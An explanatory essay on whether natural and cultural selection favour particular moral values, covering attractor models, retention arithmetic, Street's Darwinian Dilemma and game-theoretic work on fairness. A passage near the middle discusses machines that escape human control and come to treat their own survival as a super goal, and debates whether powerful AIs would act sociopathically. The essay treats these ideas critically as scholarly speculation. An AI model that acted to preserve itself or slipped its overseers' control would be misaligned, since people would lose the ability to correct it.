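# Does natural selection favour particular moral values, and what would that show? Value attractors and the Darwinian Dilemma

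## What is being asked, and which ideas does it rest on?

Moral codes gain and lose followers as people convert to them, raise children in them, fail to pass them on and sometimes die for them. Over many generations, this changes what a population believes about right and wrong. Evolutionary theorists ask whether the process favours some values over others, and moral philosophers ask whether its results bear on which values are correct.

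Suppose the agents in a population can take up or drop any moral code at all. One lives by the Ten Commandments, another thinks pleasure is the only good, and a third thinks counting blades of grass is the highest calling. An agent's value system is the set of things it treats as worth pursuing or as required, together with their priorities. Although agents can hold any value system, some systems would still fare better than others. Agents who think it wrong both to have children and to seek converts leave no successors, so their code disappears when they die. Agents who think both are duties will probably be more numerous in a century than they are now. On a simple model of such losses, the value system that loses holders most slowly comes to dominate the remaining population, even if no agent ever aimed at that.

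Three questions come out of this case, and it is easy to run them together.

Which moral codes last is a question about causes and numbers. Game theory, simulations and history all bear on it, and a person with no moral opinions could work out the answer.

Are people justified in their moral beliefs, given that evolution helped to produce them? Unlike the imaginary agents, real people never had a free choice. They inherited dispositions from ancestors who survived, and if a process would have given someone a belief whether or not it was true, that looks like a reason to trust the belief less. Philosophers call this kind of argument an evolutionary debunking argument. Dale and Saad write in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such arguments aim to show that some human values are "epistemically defective", meaning badly grounded as beliefs. Sharon Street, a philosopher at New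 York University, used the same evolutionary history in an influential argument against one theory of what moral truth is. She published this argument, the Darwinian Dilemma, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2006).

One question is whether a moral code's survival makes it right, is only a sign that it is right, or has no bearing on whether it is right.

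Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Proof that warrior codes outlast pacifist ones would not give anyone a reason to fight. A debunking argument could succeed even if no moral code had a long-run advantage, because it requires only that selection shaped human moral beliefs in the past for reasons unconnected with their truth.

### Selection, with and without genes

In one of Darwin's examples, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more offspring. The offspring have long legs too, and the trait spreads. *The Units of Selection* (1970), by the biologist Richard Lewontin, reduces this reasoning to three principles: individuals differ from one another, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three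 hold, the population changes.

Natural selection can work without genes. Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents because of culture. Selection also doesn't require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, their proportions will still change if one divides faster. Likewise, one moral code can end up with most of the holders even if moral codes don't compete for anything.

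Fitness also depends on surroundings. In an experiment that Lewontin reviewed, the biologist Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA with the raw materials for more RNA and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the resistant strand doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. At those rates, an equal mixture would contain about 40,000 resistant strands for every original one after an hour, if the raw materials lasted. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so neither had an advantage. It therefore makes little sense to call a moral code fit without specifying the place and time.

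One way natural selection can influence values is through genes, though indirectly. As Street grants, whether a person accepts that one ought to help those who help you probably depends far more on upbringing and culture than on genetic differences. But over much of evolutionary history, genes plausibly influenced a more basic, unreflective tendency to feel that a situation calls for a response. A bird that feels a pull towards feeding its chicks has a primitive version of this tendency. On Street's account, natural selection acted directly on such tendencies, which in turn influenced the judgements that people make once they can talk and reflect.

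Moral values can also spread through learning. Culture in this sense covers any socially learned information, including norms. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people learn it from parents, other members of the older generation, peers, books and the internet. They favour prestigious individuals when they copy, and they tend to conform to the majority. *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* compares this process with genetic change. When learners imitate successful people, a behaviour can spread much as a gene variant does under natural selection. When they copy more or less at random, the outcome resembles genetic drift, which is change by chance. Because a norm can pass from teacher to pupil, it can spread even if it lowers its holders' birth rate. A rule of celibacy, for example, can spread by instruction even though those who keep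 it have no children to inherit it.

The comparison has limits. Cultural copying is error-prone, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) explains, the less faithful the copying, the stronger selection must be to preserve a useful variant. Conformity can partly make up for these errors. In Henrich and Boyd's 1998 model, individuals are poor at inferring what others think, but their preference for the most common view keeps it common from one generation to the next. Norms can also change as they are passed on, without any selection among the people who hold them. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, found that over generations of learners, a group can go from regarding an action as merely inadvisable to regarding it as forbidden and punishable. Stricter norms may therefore be common in a society even if strictness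 never helped people outlive or outnumber others.

Some critics, including Lewontin by 1999, reject the whole analogy. In that year, he and Fracchia argued that culture has no counterpart to biological reproduction or natural selection, and that evolutionary accounts leave out the power relations and particular histories that explain cultural change. This is a serious warning against assuming that every widespread norm outcompeted its rivals. It has less force against the modest claim that codes differ in how well they keep and recruit holders. That claim requires only that we can recognise roughly the same code in different people at different times.

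The remaining route is deliberate choice, which is also the closest to the imaginary case. *Moral Enhancement*, a paper on technologies for altering people's social preferences, assumes that agents will be more likely to adopt a preference if others who have it appear to do well. Choice of this kind is itself a form of differential success. One objection, similar to a worry of Elliott Sober's recorded in the Stanford entry, is that if people's reasons fully explain their choices, "selection" is just a new name for ordinary persuasion. The objection seems right about the moment of choosing, but the choice also has consequences afterwards. Someone who adopts a self-destructive code after careful and excellent reasoning is still just as likely to die from it, which reduces the number of people who hold the code.

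### Attractors and basins of attraction

Selection may move a population towards an attractor, which is a state that the population approaches from nearby states and then stays in. The attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the population ends up there.

Suppose a country has cars but no traffic law, and each driver picks a side of the road and, after enough near misses, changes to whichever side most others use. The state of the population is the share of drivers who keep left. If that share starts at 60 per cent, keeping left is the safer habit, so some of the others switch, which makes keeping left safer still, and the share climbs until everyone does it. If it starts at 40 per cent, the same process leads everyone to keep right. The system therefore has two attractors, and the boundary between their basins is at one half. A population at exactly one half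 is in equilibrium, and could in principle stay there, because no driver gains by switching. But this state is not an attractor, because a single change of habit would tip the population one way or the other.

In *The Economics of Convention* (1996), the economist H. Peyton Young used the history of European driving rules to illustrate a general theory of this kind. Conventions coordinate people's expectations when more than one equilibrium is possible. They often grow out of accumulated precedents, and chance affects both how they form and how others replace them. Once a convention exists, people follow it because they expect others to, as Young notes in an encyclopedia article on social norms. Someone who knows only that a country drives on the left can therefore guess at its past, but cannot infer whether left is the better side.

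An attractor can also be a stable mixture of types. Drivers do best by joining the majority, but in some populations the rarer type has the advantage. Suppose each of two types spreads whenever it is the less common one, and their advantages cancel when the numbers are equal. The population then settles at half and half from almost any starting mixture, and selection keeps it there. Darwin similarly explained certain plants with two forms of flower by arguing that each form benefits from the existence of the other, so neither takes over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* discusses the case as evidence that selection can explain why a population stays the same as well as why it changes. Selection on values could therefore lead to a lasting mixture of moral codes as well as to one code taking over.

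Mathematical ecologists also use the word for cycles, in which a population repeatedly passes through the same series of states. The lecture notes *Attractors and Their Types* give an example in which a cycle and a steady state coexist, each with its own basin. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and others who study culture use "attractor" differently, for a form that people keep recreating when they reconstruct what they have seen or heard. Cooks who know a cuisine, for example, arrive at similar versions of a dish without copying a recipe. Such shared habits of mind may be one cause of an attractor in the population sense, but "attractor" here always means a state of the population.

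### What moral realists believe, and who disagrees

Whether lasting makes a moral code right depends on what rightness is. Moral realists believe that some moral truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. As Street uses the term, these attitudes include desires, approval and disapproval, judgements about what is a reason for what, and unreflective tendencies to feel that something is called for. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 62 per cent of the philosophers who responded accepted or leaned towards moral realism.

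Street explains the relevant kind of independence with the judgement that Hitler was morally depraved. Its truth depends in one way on Hitler's own attitudes, since it would have been false if he had valued peace and universal human rights instead of dictatorial power and genocide. But realists hold that, given what he did value, he was depraved whatever anyone, including Hitler, thinks about the matter, now or after any amount of reflection. On this view, he would have been just as depraved if he had won the war and persuaded every living person to admire him. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau calls this stance-independence.

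This condition is stronger than it may look. Many antirealists agree that a person can be wrong about morality, and that thinking an act permissible does not make it so. But they deny that moral truths are independent of the whole set of attitudes that people hold or would hold on reflection.

Realists disagree about what kind of fact a moral fact is. Non-naturalists believe that moral facts cannot be reduced to natural facts and play no part in causal explanation. On their view, the wrongness of cruelty is a further fact, beyond any that psychology or biology could discover about cruelty.

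Moral naturalists hold instead that moral facts are identical with, or constituted by, natural facts. Street likens this to the identity of water and H₂O. A naturalist who identified goodness with some condition of human flourishing, for instance, could say that goodness has effects, as water does. Naturalists disagree about whether anyone will ever be able to state the identity in full, and Street counts only some versions of naturalism as realist.

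Constructivists think moral truths are determined by what follows from the standpoint of agents who already value things. Street illustrates this with reflective equilibrium, the state someone would reach by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. On one constructivist view, a person has a reason to keep a promise if she would judge, in that state, that she has one. She can have the reason without noticing it, but not if nothing she values supports it.

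Error theorists agree with realists that moral judgements purport to state facts, but think there are no such facts. On this view, "torture is wrong" has the same form as "copper conducts electricity" but is never true. J. L. Mackie, the theory's best-known defender, argued that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe and that people would need a special faculty to detect them. An error theorist can still study which moral codes last, but would deny that lasting, or anything else, makes a code right.

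## Why might the slowest-decaying values come to dominate?

The argument that selection favours the longest-lasting values has no standard statement, so the version given here is a reconstruction. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, sketched its nearest mathematical relative, and the AI researcher Mark Waser has defended a similar claim about ethics since 2008. The argument runs as follows:

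1. Agents can hold any value system, and they hold a variety of them.
2. Value systems differ in their decay rates, the rates at which they lose holders through death, conversion or faulty transmission, net of the holders they gain. They differ partly because of what they tell their holders to do.
3. Each generation gets its values mostly from the one before, so a system's decay rate stays much the same over time.
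4. When groups shrink at different constant rates, the group that shrinks most slowly makes up an ever larger share of what remains.

Therefore, given enough time, nearly everyone left will hold the slowest-decaying value system, or belong to a stable mixture of systems that shrinks more slowly than any other.

The argument needs agents to hold only two different value systems between them. The last premise is arithmetic, but it could be false that a value system's content affects how fast it loses holders, or that it keeps losing them at a steady rate.

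### The model without conversion

Let a system's retention, r, be the number of people who will hold it in the next generation for each person who holds it now. A system that loses 1 per cent of its holders per generation has r = 0.99. If r stays constant, the number of holders after t generations is the starting number times r^t.

Suppose a million people are divided among three value systems. System A retains its adherents best but starts with only 1 per cent of the population.

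| Generation | A (r = 0.99) | B (r = 0.95) | C (r = 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 (1%) | 490,000 (49%) | 500,000 (50%) |
| 50 | 6,050 (13%) | 37,700 (81%) | 2,580 (6%) |
| 100 | 3,660 (56%) | 2,900 (44%) | 13 (0.2%) |
| 200 | 1,340 (99%) | 17 (1%) | 0 |

A eventually dominates, but it doesn't overtake B until the 95th generation, which for humans would take more than 2,000 years. A historian looking at generation 50 would find B with four fifths of the population and might well conclude that selection had favoured B. A smaller difference in retention would make this take far longer. If B's retention were 0.989, A would need about 3,850 generations, or nearly 100,000 years, to catch up.

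By generation 200, A has lost 87 per cent of its holders, and it dominates only because the others have lost a larger share of theirs. If nothing changed, A would be down to its last holder after about 900 generations.

The argument also applies to growing populations, where the "slowest-decaying" values are the fastest-growing ones. If every holder in the example left twice as many successors, the retentions would be 1.98, 1.90 and 1.80 and the population would grow rapidly, but the percentages in the table would stay the same, because the shares depend only on the ratios between the retentions.

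### The model with conversion

So far, r has included everything that adds or removes holders. Separating conversion from the rest is useful because people who leave one value system usually join another.

Take just A and B. In each generation, 99 per cent of A's holders and 95 per cent of B's survive or leave a successor. Then 5 per cent of each group's survivors convert to the other system. Multiplying these figures gives the average contribution of each present holder to the next generation:

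| | From each A holder | From each B holder |
|---|---|---|
| A holders in the next generation | 0.9405 | 0.0475 |
| B holders in the next generation | 0.0495 | 0.9025 |

A grid of numbers like this is a matrix. Suppose it is applied to 10,000 people, of whom 5,895 hold A and 4,105 hold B. After some die or fail to pass on their values, 5,836 and 3,900 remain. Then 292 people switch from A to B, and 195 switch from B to A. The next generation therefore has 5,739 holders of A and 3,997 of B. The population has shrunk by 2.6 per cent, but the proportions are still 59 to 41. A loses more people than it gains through conversion, but it keeps its share because a smaller fraction of its holders die or fail to pass it on.

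A mode, or eigenvector, of the matrix is a combination that keeps its proportions when the matrix acts on it. The 59-to-41 mixture is one mode, and it shrinks by a factor of about 0.974 per generation. The matrix has one other mode, with a factor of about 0.869. No population could consist of this second mode alone, because it pairs a surplus of one system with a shortage of the other. But any starting population is some amount of the 59-to-41 mixture plus some amount of this imbalance. The imbalance shrinks faster, so after 50 generations it has lost more than 99 per cent of its size relative to the mixture, and the population consists almost entirely of the slowest-decaying mode.

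The attractor here is therefore a mixture of A and B, which the population reaches from any starting mix. If A begins with 1 per cent of the population, it passes one half after 19 generations and then levels off near 59 per cent, and B never dies out before A does. In the earlier example, one system took over completely because, without conversion, each mode is a single value system.

Unequal conversion can reverse the order. Suppose that in each generation 10 per cent of A's survivors convert to B, and only 1 per cent of B's convert to A. In the long run, about 13 per cent of the population holds A and 87 per cent holds B, even though A's holders survive better. A code can therefore help its holders survive and still end up in the minority if their children find the alternative more appealing.

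Claidière and colleagues use matrices of this kind to describe culture in general. In one example with made-up numbers, English speakers borrow the Latin word "data" and pronounce it either "dar-ta" or "day-ta". The two pronunciations are equally good at reproducing themselves. But people who mostly hear "dar-ta" often end up saying "day-ta", which fits English sound patterns better, and few people switch the other way. "Day-ta" starts at 0.1 per cent of utterances and settles at 86 per cent after 40 steps. This can happen without "dar-ta" speakers dying sooner or having fewer children. Claidière and colleagues regard Darwinian selection as the special case in which each type affects almost nothing except its own numbers.

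### What happens when the assumptions fail

The calculations so far rest on three assumptions, none quite true of people: that they inherit values faithfully, that rates stay fixed in a stable environment, and that a value system's retention doesn't depend on what everyone else believes.

Selection among values depends on how reliably they are inherited. If half of each group's survivors converted to the other group in every generation, the population would be split 50–50 between A and B, however much better A survived. Random copying errors weaken selection in the same way, but errors that mostly go in one direction help determine which values the population ends up with. If people tend to soften a demanding moral rule into one that is easier to believe, the easier rule can spread even if the demanding one is better for survival.

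Average retention is the wrong way to rank value systems in a changing environment, because retention multiplies from one generation to the next. Suppose system A keeps 99 per cent of its holders in nineteen generations out of twenty, but only 30 per cent in the twentieth, when there is a plague or a war. System B keeps 95 per cent in every generation. A's average retention is slightly higher, at 95.6 per cent, but over the full twenty generations A keeps about a quarter of its holders and B keeps more than a third. B therefore wins in the long run, even though anyone who measured both systems during the good years would have picked A.

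Retention can also depend on how popular a system already is. Beheim and Baldini (2012) work through an example in *Evolutionary Decomposition and the Mechanisms of Cultural Change*. They first split any change in how common a trait is into six parts: differences in how many children people have, differences between children and their parents, deaths, immigration, emigration, and changes of mind. This comes close to breaking a decay rate into its components.

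They then simulated an island on which about 1,000 people settle. Roughly a fifth follow "Snoobism", an invented creed that celebrates large families and a safe, frugal life. A census every five years records each person's beliefs. Snoobs have more children and lower death rates from the beginning, yet for a century they stay at 20 to 25 per cent of the population because more people abandon the creed than adopt it. Later, it gains more converts than it loses, and after 270 years nearly everyone is a Snoob. When Beheim and Baldini fitted rival explanations to the census records, conformity, the rule they had programmed in, fitted best.

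So Snoobism had no fixed r. Its retention rose from mediocre when it was unpopular to excellent once it was common. A population that behaves like this can have more than one attractor, like the drivers choosing a side of the road.

The example also assumes that every system is there from the start, and selection that only removes things can't create new ones. Biologists have run into the same limit in arguments over the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life on Earth regulates its environment to keep the planet habitable. The Earth has no offspring, so some defenders of the hypothesis appeal to selection by survival alone. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* raises the worry that, without copying and new variation, this kind of selection can only sort what was there at the start. *The evolution of Gaia(s)* makes the related point that such selection can explain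 why the survivors have lasting properties, but not why anything would tend to acquire them.

For values, this means that the winner in the table is only the slowest-decaying of the three systems listed. A far more durable one might exist that nobody has thought of. But people keep inventing moral ideas, so more durable systems could still appear. *How Information Evolves* (2026) describes simulations in which new structures keep forming, and longer-lasting ones get more chances to become parts of later structures. A few stable patterns come to dominate, alongside many rare ones, although nobody programmed in a target or a copying mechanism. The simulations used rough rules for how stable each structure was, so they are evidence about what follows from differences in stability, but not about whether moral codes differ in that way.

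### Is this just saying that what lasts, lasts?

The argument is empty if the only evidence that a value system decays slowly is that people still hold it. In that case, the claim that the slowest-decaying systems are the ones still around could not be false. Claidière and colleagues admit a similar limit in their own approach. They say that attraction is a statistical description of how a population changes, and that the explanation must come from elsewhere, such as human psychology or the local environment.

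But people who tell this kind of story usually mean that a code lasted because of its content, and that can be false. If 1,024 villages each had their own moral code, and a flood in every generation destroyed half of the remaining villages at random, one village would be left after ten generations. Its code would have had no effect on its survival.

Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, apply this distinction to things that never reproduce. The biologist Ford Doolittle has proposed that natural selection can act through survival alone, and they agree that it can within a population. If some members acquire traits that make them more likely to survive, those traits become more common among the survivors, and over time survival depends less on luck. They see a more serious problem when there is only one such thing, because then there is no population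 for selection to act on. Applying the argument to a single worldwide culture with a single value system would raise the same problem.

Even when luck doesn't explain why one set of values outlasts another, the content of the values may not explain it either. Hermida and Okasha describe a case in which grey squirrels forage better than red ones and drive them to extinction. One species outlasts the other, but only as a side effect of competition between individual squirrels. Similarly, a moral code might disappear because the people who held it had no resistance to smallpox. Beheim and Baldini would therefore reserve words like "selection" and "fitness" for cases with evidence that the trait caused the outcome. A correlation between a creed and large families could be due to the age or income of its followers.

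To get a prediction from the argument, someone has to estimate the retention rates before seeing the result. A researcher could survey parents and their grown children, work out what share of the children in each group kept their parents' values, and forecast each group's share of the population several generations ahead. The forecast could easily fail. A demographer extrapolating from Snoobism's first century would have wrongly expected it to remain a minority creed.

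A bolder version uses what a code requires to predict how well it keeps its holders. The prediction is easy for the code that forbids both children and converts. It is much less obvious that, among societies with similar wealth, diseases and weapons, codes that require kindness to strangers keep more of their holders than codes that forbid it, but that claim could be tested and found wrong.

### Which values would decay slowly?

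The model does not specify which values have a high r, and writers who start from the same idea disagree about this. *On Evolved Values*, by the economist Robin Hanson, predicts that future agents will mainly value reproduction. *The Viability Criterion* (2025), a blog post that judges value systems by their stability under selection rather than by whether they are right, favours complexity, intelligence and coherence. It also maintains that coercion, deception and exploitation undermine the conditions they depend on. That would be good news, but it is a claim about retention rates and needs evidence.

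Anthony Berglas gives a bleaker answer in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, a LessWrong forum post. The orthogonality thesis, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that an agent's goals are independent of its intelligence, so a brilliant machine might have no goal except making paper clips. Berglas imagines several such machines, no longer under human control, one of which loses this goal through a random error. Because it no longer uses resources on paper clips, it survives better than the others and eventually replaces them. He writes that giving a machine a goal is like balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil might stay up for a long time, but once it falls it won't get up again. He concludes that existence is the "one and only super goal" of any agent.

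Suppose making paper clips lowers each machine's retention by 1 per cent per generation. The descendants of a single defector among a thousand machines would then outnumber all the rest after about 690 generations, which might not be long for software. So the takeover follows if errors happen and nobody corrects them. But a machine whose goal is to make paper clips has a good reason to check its copies for this error, since a copy without the goal won't make any. It could also postpone making paper clips and compete just as hard as the defector in the meantime. Machines that don't check will keep changing until some happen on goals that they do protect. In that case selection favours well-protected goals, which could include making paper clips.

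Talk of a super goal also confuses what selection favours with what agents want. In Berglas's own example, an apple tree survives because people like apples and look after it, and the tree doesn't have to want anything. Parents who love their children and never think about genes may well leave more descendants than people who think about little else. None of this refutes the orthogonality thesis as Berglas describes it, because that thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent could have. It would still be true if agents with some of those goals didn't last.

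Some internet writers have turned the argument into an extinction test for terminal values, the things an agent values for their own sake. A terminal value fails if it tends to die out along with its holders. On a strict version, a value passes only if someone could restate it as the survival of something long-lived, such as a family line or a tradition. This rules out much less than it seems to, because countless conflicting aims pass, including the survival of a nation and the survival of its worst enemy. The strict version also dismisses the values that fail as meaningless, which doesn't follow, since people can understand and care about a value that is bound to die out.

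Another version that circulates online treats a culture as an organism. An animal that needs calories benefits from having the rule "honey is good" in its genes. On this view, a culture likewise needs certain rules, beginning with "our culture is good", while many of its other rules only mark membership. People who follow their taste for honey may destroy the bees, so a culture also needs a rule against hurting bees if there is to be honey next year. This version can at least be tested, because a supposedly essential rule isn't essential if a society can drop it and keep its members just as well as before.

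### Is ethics an attractor?

Mark Waser thinks cooperative values are the ones that last. *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (Waser 2014) restates an argument he first made in 2008 against Steve Omohundro, who had warned that AIs would pursue resources as human sociopaths do unless they had explicit goals to the contrary. Waser replied that any agent with enough foresight will realise it can ignore others' interests only briefly, before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". He believes evolution has attractors of this sort, and that the range of stable minds is therefore much smaller than the range of possible ones.

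Fox and Shulman objected in 2010 that an AI might be too powerful for any villagers to threaten. Waser claims in response that many diverse agents do better than one immense agent, so sociability will eventually become a stronger drive than sociopathy even in an AI that nobody can constrain. He doesn't estimate how long this would take, and in the table above the better system needed 95 generations to pull ahead. He concedes that a badly designed intelligence could remain sociopathic for long enough to be a problem.

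The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made Waser's claim more precise and more modest. His paper *Ethics as an Attractor* (2008) defines a code of social behaviour as any set of rules, habits or principles that an agent adopts to guide how it treats others in its society. Such a code counts as an ethics only if it meets four conditions: the agent could adopt it or not without immediate disaster; the agent can reason about what would happen if things were different; the code leads the agent to do things that it believes it would not otherwise do; and the agent believes that these things benefit others.

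The definition excludes much cooperation. Ants don't have an ethics, because they can't adopt or abandon their habits. A trader who is honest only because cheats lose customers doesn't have one either, at least as far as honesty goes, since he would behave the same way without an ethics. As an example of ethics, Goertzel recalls that when he was five, he gave his little sister a toy he was enjoying and remarked that it sometimes feels good to do something for someone else that you don't want to do.

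The definition also separates the claim that societies tend to end up with some ethics from the claim that they tend to end up with a particular one. Waser's argument conflates the two. Goertzel defends only the first claim, and thinks that which codes are attractors will depend on the agents and the society.

Goertzel argues that even that claim holds only among agents of roughly equal ability. Oppressed people can revolt because they are about as capable as their oppressors, apart from the social system that holds them down. He imagines a society like the one in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, in which a smarter and stronger class rules the rest. The rulers kill or recruit any capable person born among the ruled, and they kill or demote their own weaker members. After enough generations, there would be pressure towards ethical behaviour within each class but not between them. The stable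 outcome would be two decent communities, one of which exploits the other. Goertzel doesn't expect this to happen among humans, but he thinks AIs could differ from each other far more than people do.

Waser replied in the comments that slavery is a counterexample. He argued that it ended because it was less profitable in the long run than fair cooperation, not because slaves revolted. Goertzel correctly answered that slaves were never less capable than their owners, whatever racists believed, so slavery doesn't test the case he had in mind. Waser's explanation also doesn't fit Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, where slaves won their freedom by revolt. Profit could still protect the weak in Goertzel's imaginary society, but only as long as the strong gained more by trading with them than by taking what they had. It would not protect them if they had nothing the strong needed.

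Goertzel also allows that ethics may not be the only attractor, even among equals, so a society that starts far from having an ethics may settle into something very different.

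## Which moral values are stable when success depends on what others value?

Snoobism, the invented creed in Beheim and Baldini's simulation, lost followers while it was rare and gained them once it was common. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, meaning that how well a type does depends on how common it and its rivals are. R. A. Fisher used the idea to explain why about half of all animals in species such as the northern elephant seal are male, even though most males never mate. Fisher reasoned, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* explains, that when females outnumber males, the average son has more offspring than the average daughter, so parents of sons have more grandchildren. The rarer sex always has the advantage, so the numbers settle at half and half, even though a herd with fewer males could raise just as many pups.

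Moral codes can depend on each other in the same way. Honesty pays better among people who shun liars than among people who admire them. Evolutionary game theorists usually model this with the replicator equation. The version that Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, use works generation by generation:

new share = old share × (average payoff to the code ÷ average payoff in the population)

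"Payoff" can mean children or imitators, whichever spreads the code. It replaces the decay model's fixed retention, r, and changes whenever the make-up of the population changes.

Suppose people meet in random pairs, and each can pay 1 to give the other 3. This donation game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, because each person does better by keeping the money, but both do better if both give than if both keep it. Suppose everyone also has an income of 2 from elsewhere. If a share p of the population always gives, a giver expects 3p + 1 and a keeper expects 3p + 2. Givers who start with 99 per cent of the population fall below half after 19 generations and below 1 per cent after 28. A giver's payoff drops from about 4 to about 1 over this period, so the code has no single decay rate.

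The average payoff also falls as keepers take over, from nearly 4 when almost everyone gave to just over 2. Selection can therefore favour a code at every step and still leave everyone worse off, including the people who hold it.

### Who meets whom

Givers lose in this example because pairing is random. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2007) explains in a lecture that with random pairing, both types meet the same mix of partners, so the type that gives nothing must come out ahead. Givers can win if they meet other givers more often than they would by chance.

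Let σ (sigma) be the strength of this tendency. A person meets someone with the same code with probability σ, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A giver's chance of receiving the gift of 3 is therefore higher than a keeper's by σ. Givers gain 3σ on average from this difference and lose 1 by giving, so they spread if σ is above 1/3, however many of them there are.

Family is the most familiar source of such pairing. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection can favour helping relatives, because a relative is likely to carry the same genes as the helper. Hamilton's rule says that a gene for helping spreads if relatedness times benefit exceeds cost. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings, so with these costs and benefits, selection favours giving between full siblings but not between half-siblings. If the benefit were 5, selection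 would also favour giving between half-siblings, but still not between first cousins, whose relatedness is 1/8. The same arithmetic applies to values that children learn from their parents.

Giving can also succeed if the same two people keep meeting. A person who follows the code called tit for tat gives at the first meeting and afterwards does whatever the partner did last time. Let w be the chance that each meeting is followed by another. Two followers of tit for tat each earn 2 per meeting, for an average total of 2/(1 − w). A keeper who meets a follower earns 3 at the first meeting and nothing afterwards. Against a follower, then, following beats keeping whenever w is above 1/3, which is again the cost of giving divided by its benefit.

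But a person who follows tit for tat loses 1 on meeting a keeper and gets nothing back. If pairs meet ten times on average, tit for tat spreads only when more than one person in 18 follows it. Below that share, keepers take over. So reciprocity adds an attractor without removing the old one. The biologist Richard Alexander extended the idea to reputation, where onlookers repay a good deed. Reciprocity can then work between people who never meet twice, as long as others hear what they did.

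### Dividing a cake

Skyrms's best-known simulations are about fairness. Two people each write down how much of a cake they want. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The two are in the same position, since neither baked the cake and neither is hungrier.

If everyone demands half the cake, no small group of newcomers with a different demand can do as well. No other single demand has this property. But a population can also get stuck in an unequal mixture, such as one where half the people are modest and demand one third, and the other half are greedy and demand two thirds. The modest always get their third. The greedy get two thirds from a modest partner and nothing from a greedy one, so they average a third too. Someone who makes the fair demand of half gets it only from modest partners and averages a quarter.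 Selection therefore removes people who demand half from this population, even though the mixture wastes an average of a third of the cake.

Alexander and Skyrms divided ten dimes instead of a cake and ran the replicator equation from 100,000 random starting points:

| Where the population ended | Share of starting points |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62.2% |
| Some demand 4, the rest 6 | 27.5% |
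| Some demand 3, the rest 7 | 8.8% |
| Some demand 2, the rest 8 | 1.5% |
| Some demand 1, the rest 9 | 0.04% |

Equal division has the largest basin of attraction, but well over a third of the starting points lead elsewhere. Random experiments by individuals would eventually move the population out of an unequal mixture, and Young proved that as experiments become rarer, the share of time a population spends at equal division approaches 100 per cent. Alexander and Skyrms rightly find this a weak explanation, because in a population of 10,000 stuck at 4 and 6, 1,334 of the people who demand 6 would have to try demanding 5 at the same time.

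Correlated pairing works much faster. *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* (D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny, 1998) describes what happens in Skyrms's model when players can demand only a third, a half or two thirds of a cake. Once the correlation reaches 0.2, the unequal mixture virtually disappears and almost every starting point leads to equal division. At that correlation, a few fair newcomers meet each other at least a fifth of the time and average 0.35 of a cake, while the greedy and the modest average 0.33. Fair newcomers begin to do better than the others when the correlation passes one sixth.

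Living near one another has a similar effect. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 agents on a square grid, where each bargained with its eight neighbours and then copied the most successful of them. Equal division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of trials, after about 16 generations on average. It failed only when fewer than 17 agents had demanded half at the start. When the simulation gave each agent new random neighbours every generation, equal division took over in about 68 per cent of trials. So most of the difference came from fixed neighbours rather than the copying rule.

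Fair neighbourhoods grow at their edges, which explains the result. An agent at the edge that demands 6 gets nothing from its three fair neighbours. Even if its other five neighbours all demand 4, it earns only 30 dimes. The fair agents it faces earn 35, and those behind them earn 40, so the agents on the boundary copy the fair ones.

D'Arms and colleagues reproduced Skyrms's results in a finite population, but they doubt that his form of correlation is realistic. Greedy people do well with modest partners and badly with each other, so if they can recognise each other, they have reason to stay apart. This objection applies less to the grid because nobody on it chooses a partner, which also makes it a better model of a farming village than of a city. D'Arms and colleagues also question whether a habit of demanding half is a concept of justice. The game doesn't cover the harder cases, in which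 one person is needier or did more of the work.

### Agents who can want anything

Real people choose what to demand, based on what they want and what they believe about others. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way to model this, which economists call the indirect evolutionary approach. Agents may have any preferences, and they choose whatever serves those preferences best, but the number of successors they leave depends only on their material payoff. For example, someone who would rather be poor than dishonest stays honest even when that makes them poor, and then leaves only as many successors as any other poor person.

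Güth and Yaari studied the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. They found that a preference for rejecting small offers can outcompete selfishness. Torsell points out in *Egalitarianism and Evolution* that this depends on people being able to see each other's preferences. If others can see that a person would reject a small offer, they offer her more, and she rarely has to reject anything. If they can't, she gets the same offers as everyone else and loses money each time she refuses. Huck and Oechssler later found that punishing low offers can persist even when people know only how common each preference is.

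Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya generalised the point in 2007. If preferences are hidden and pairing is random, people in any stable population behave as if they cared only about their own material payoffs. More exactly, they play a Nash equilibrium of the material game, where nobody could gain by changing only their own behaviour.

Such an equilibrium can break down when people can see one another's preferences. Suppose everyone in a village works alone and earns 1. Two people who worked together would earn 2 each, but anyone who tried it with an unwilling partner would earn nothing. Working alone is stable if nobody can tell who is willing. But if a few willing newcomers can recognise one another, they will work together when paired with each other and alone when paired with villagers, so they will earn more than the villagers.

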